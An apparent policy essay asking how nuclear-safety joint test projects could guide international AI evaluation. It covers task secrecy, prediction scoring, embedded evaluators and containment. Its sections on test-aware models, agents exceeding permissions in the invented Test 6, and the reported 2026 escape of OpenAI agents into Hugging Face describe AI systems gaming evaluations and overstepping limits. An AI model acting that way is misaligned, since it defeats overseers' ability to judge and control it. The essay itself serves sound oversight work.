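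An AI project would need almost the opposite confidentiality rules from the nuclear projects, which describe the accidents they simulate fairly freely but withhold the measurements for years. It should publish its main results within weeks, because people are already using the models, and keep the test tasks confidential, because they lose their value once developers can train on them.

This also gives countries less reason to wait. Nuclear data are still useful after ten years, but a country that waited as long for AI data would get transcripts from models that nobody runs any more. It could read the published scores without paying, but it would have had no say in the tests and no practice in running them.

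The results of repeating a test at a second host would be easier to interpret in AI evaluation than they were in the nuclear projects. ATLAS and LSTF copy different reactors, so their results can differ because of the reactor design. Two AI institutes can test the same model, and if the developer doesn't update it between tests, any difference in results must come from the set-up or from chance.

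Prediction is the hardest feature to transfer. A blind calculation of a PKL test checks a code that a regulator will later apply to a power plant. No comparable code exists for AI, so a correct forecast of one model's score may show only that the forecaster knows the field. An institute could still use predictions to check whether a cheap automated test forecasts the result of an expensive one, or whether a developer's claims about its safeguards are true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify such claims, which serve as predictions if they are numerical and made before the test.

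### An illustration with three hosts

The following project and its numbers are invented. Ten countries join. One institute hosts cyber tests, another biology tests and a third agent tests. The hosts propose six tests and leave two places open.

| Test | Host | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyber | Can the model break into an isolated copy of an office network? |
| 2 | cyber | Does a tenfold token limit change the result? |
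| 3 | biology | How much does the model help beginners with a harmless laboratory task? |
| 4 | biology | Does it keep refusing dangerous requests in long conversations? |
| 5 | agent | Does it keep confidential information out of e-mails? |
| 6 | agent | Does it respect its permissions when they stand in the way of a task? |
| 7 (open) | agent | Test 5 in two more languages |
| 8 (open) | agent | Test 6 with several agents working together |

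The biology host first suggests that experts grade the model's written advice in Test 3. The members object that good advice may not help a beginner, so the host agrees to have beginners attempt the task with and without the model. Two members request Test 7 because their citizens use the model in those languages. The members leave the last place empty until they have the first results, then choose Test 8.

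Before each test, every member submits a band that should contain the result four times out of five. A member could always be right by predicting anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the score has to penalise wide bands as well as misses. A standard rule for such bands is

score = width of the band + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it,

where a lower score is better. The factor is 10 because it equals 2 divided by the permitted share of misses, 0.2. With that factor, members get the best expected score by submitting the band they really believe in.

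In Test 6, the agent exceeds its permissions in 12 of 100 runs. Three of the predictions score as follows:

| Predicted band | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0–40% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1–4% | 3 | 80 | 83 |

The cautious member with the wide band does worse than the first member but better than the one who was confident and wrong. Over all eight tests, a member with well-judged bands should be right about six times. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of being right three times or fewer. The errors probably aren't independent, since a member who misjudges the model in one test is likely to misjudge it in others.

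The cyber host then repeats Test 6 with its own software and finds 27 violations in 100 runs. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 100) ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points. The gap of 15 points is 2.7 times as large, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred tries.

Members read the transcripts and notice that the agent host's software lists the agent's permissions at every step, whereas the cyber host's lists them only at the start. The cyber host adds the reminders, reruns the test and finds 14 violations. Both original results were correct, but they applied to different conditions. The cyber host's original result of 27 is the relevant one for a company that plans to use the model without reminders. If both hosts had used the same software, they would have agreed on about 12 per cent and not learned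 that the reminders made a difference.

### Four years against a few months

Phases of the nuclear projects last three or four years, while leading AI models are replaced within weeks or months. If members agreed on a list of models at the start of a phase, the last tests would be on models of only historical interest.

The contract could last longer than the test list. A four-year agreement could settle the hosts, funding, voting rules and confidentiality terms, and leave the choice of models to short rounds. If each round lasted three months, the agreement would cover sixteen of them. Members of the nuclear projects also revised their programmes after the start, though more slowly.

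Even with short rounds, AI test results would lose value in a way that old tests of water and steam don't, because a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. Methods stay useful longer than scores, but findings about methods, such as how much a larger token limit helps, may hold only for the models tested.

Fast testing also doesn't help if it starts too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which carries out such tests itself, argues that severe risks can arise much earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. It cites the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as one that final tests could not have caught. A joint project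 limited to released models would also start too late to catch risks during internal use.

### Keeping the tasks secret

Unlike a reactor, an AI model can learn from published tests. A developer may train its next model on internet text that includes the tasks and their solutions, and its score then rises even if the model is no better at what the tasks are meant to measure. The obvious answer is to keep the tasks secret.

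Secrecy makes it harder for members to find errors in the tests. In the 2025 agent exercise, members found faulty tasks by reading the transcripts. If they had seen only the scores, they would have blamed the model. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few named experts from each country see the tasks under a duty of confidentiality, as outside experts do in FIDES-II. In each round, members could then publish some tasks and replace them with new ones of similar difficulty. If a model did much better on the published tasks than on the new ones, testers would have reason to suspect that it had seen the published ones before.

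Even a secret task reaches the developer when an institute sends it to a model on the developer's computers. The project would need the developer to promise not to keep the prompts or train on them, and a way to check that it kept this promise. If anyone can download the model, the host can run everything itself, so the developer doesn't receive the task.

### Models that notice a test

The most serious scientific objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research gives this as one of three reasons why tests of finished models fall short. PKL and LSTF have no equivalent problem because water cannot recognise a test, although the instruments may disturb it slightly.

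The more often an untrustworthy model recognises a test, the less a pass shows. Suppose a trustworthy model passes 95 per cent of the time, while an untrustworthy one passes whenever it recognises the test and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If the untrustworthy model never recognises the test, a pass is nearly five times as likely to come from the trustworthy model (0.95 / 0.20), given equal numbers of each. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it passes 92 per cent of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). Both models are then almost equally likely to pass, so a pass provides hardly any evidence of trustworthiness.

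Repeating the test at a second host wouldn't help if the model recognised both as tests. Researchers can make tests more realistic, examine the model's internal workings, or study records of its real use inside the developer's company. None of these fully solves the problem, and the last two usually need the developer's cooperation.

The objection that a model may know it is being tested matters less for tests of ability. If a model breaks into a practice network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew the network was artificial. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have held back. Joint tests are therefore better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it won't.

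### Developers decide who gets in

A joint project can test an openly available model without anyone's permission. For other models, it needs the developer's cooperation, especially to see pre-release versions. Nuclear regulators are in a stronger position, because a vendor needs a licence to build its reactor and has to persuade the regulator with evidence.

In 2026, however, developers gave outside evaluators more access than before. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy of the report and other material for the review. In September, leading companies promised evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive it.

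According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can have certain material removed, such as customer data and some details of the model's architecture. As written, these terms give METR more freedom to publish than a FIDES-II member has during the closed period.

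OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR carries out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
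- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,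 promised in September.

Embedded evaluators and a joint project could make up for each other's weaknesses. The evaluators see a company's procedures and unreleased models, but each team works under terms that the company has agreed to. Government institutes can compare companies but may only have access to the public versions of their models. An embedded team could be the operating agent for a test specified by several governments, and send them the transcripts with trade secrets removed. The developer would then negotiate access once instead of ten times, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects it to see as an advantage.

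This answers the objection only as long as developers remain willing to give access. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most safety testing still takes place inside the companies. Huo (2026) notes open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A government that wants reliable access will probably need to require it by law or make it a condition of something the developer needs, as nuclear regulators do with licences.

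### A real model in an artificial setting

Nuclear engineers have to study reactor accidents in scaled-down test facilities, but AI evaluators can test the actual model. This removes the engineers' largest uncertainty, which is whether results from a scaled-down facility apply to a full-size reactor. It also weakens the case for shared facilities, since countries came together at PKL and LSTF because such facilities were rare and expensive.

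But only the model is real in such a test. Its surroundings, such as the simulated user, the imitation e-mail program or the practice network, are stand-ins too. According to Kumari, a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Apollo Research says that many risks depend as much on the company's controls and procedures as on the model. So testing the model alone is like a separate-effect test, which examines one component and can't show how the whole system behaves.

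AI testers thus have their own scaling problem: how far a result from a short task with one agent and fake tools applies to months of work by many agents with real tools. Nobody has a rule like the half-height rule for converting one into the other. Shared facilities could be worth paying for if they provided much more realistic test environments than a single institute can afford.

### Containment and the case for a few hosts

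PKL used electric rods instead of nuclear fuel, so a burst pipe could scald somebody but couldn't release radioactive material. A test of a dangerous AI agent has no such substitute for the agent itself. In this respect it is closer to a test at LOFT, which had a nuclear core.

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached systems outside the test and broke into Hugging Face. ITPro reported that a wave of similar disclosures followed, including one about an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet examined that figure.

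These incidents strengthen the case for running the most dangerous tests at a few specialised hosts. Good containment needs separate networks, constant monitoring, people who can stop a test at any hour, and regular attempts by outsiders to breach it. Ten institutes are unlikely to all do this equally well. If two of them ran these tests for everyone, the other members could inspect those two sites thoroughly.

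There are also good arguments against using this arrangement for AI evaluation. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own tests, so a government host elsewhere would not have stopped them. Strict isolation can make a test less realistic and easier for the model to recognise, and it can break tasks that need the internet. Concentrating the work also gives the hosts more power over the methods and makes members depend on hosts that may withdraw, as PKL's owner did.

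Access to the model makes the choice harder still. To test a closed model in complete isolation, the host needs a copy of it and has to protect that copy, one of the developer's most valuable possessions, from theft. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the host has to connect to them, and the test is no longer completely isolated. A specialised team could instead take its test environment to the developer's premises. Countries would then be sharing the team and its equipment more than a building.

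Shared hosts look worthwhile for cyber tests and long tests of agents with powerful tools, preferably with two hosts for each kind of test so that one can repeat the other's work. For tests of language or of ordinary refusals, the risk is small and local knowledge matters more, so institutes might as well run them themselves.

### What the United States and China are discussing

The United States and China were both members of the nuclear projects, but China is not among the founding members of the AI network. The two governments have opened a separate channel, holding their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House announced that another meeting would follow by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

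On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, however, Bessent described the result as an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's account, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no joint tests.

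VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes even that understanding. It also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives 27 November as the date of the next round. Neither government seems to have published an account of that round by early December.

So far this fits the sceptical view that rivals can talk about protocols more easily than they can share evaluations. A joint test would go further than an exchange of practices, because each side would have to accept results it didn't produce alone. As a small first step modelled on the counterpart tests, the two countries could agree on a harmless agent task, exchange predictions, run the task each on one of their own models, and then exchange transcripts. The models would differ, so a gap in the scores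 would be as hard to interpret as the one between ATLAS and LSTF. But each side would learn how the other tests, without handing over a model.
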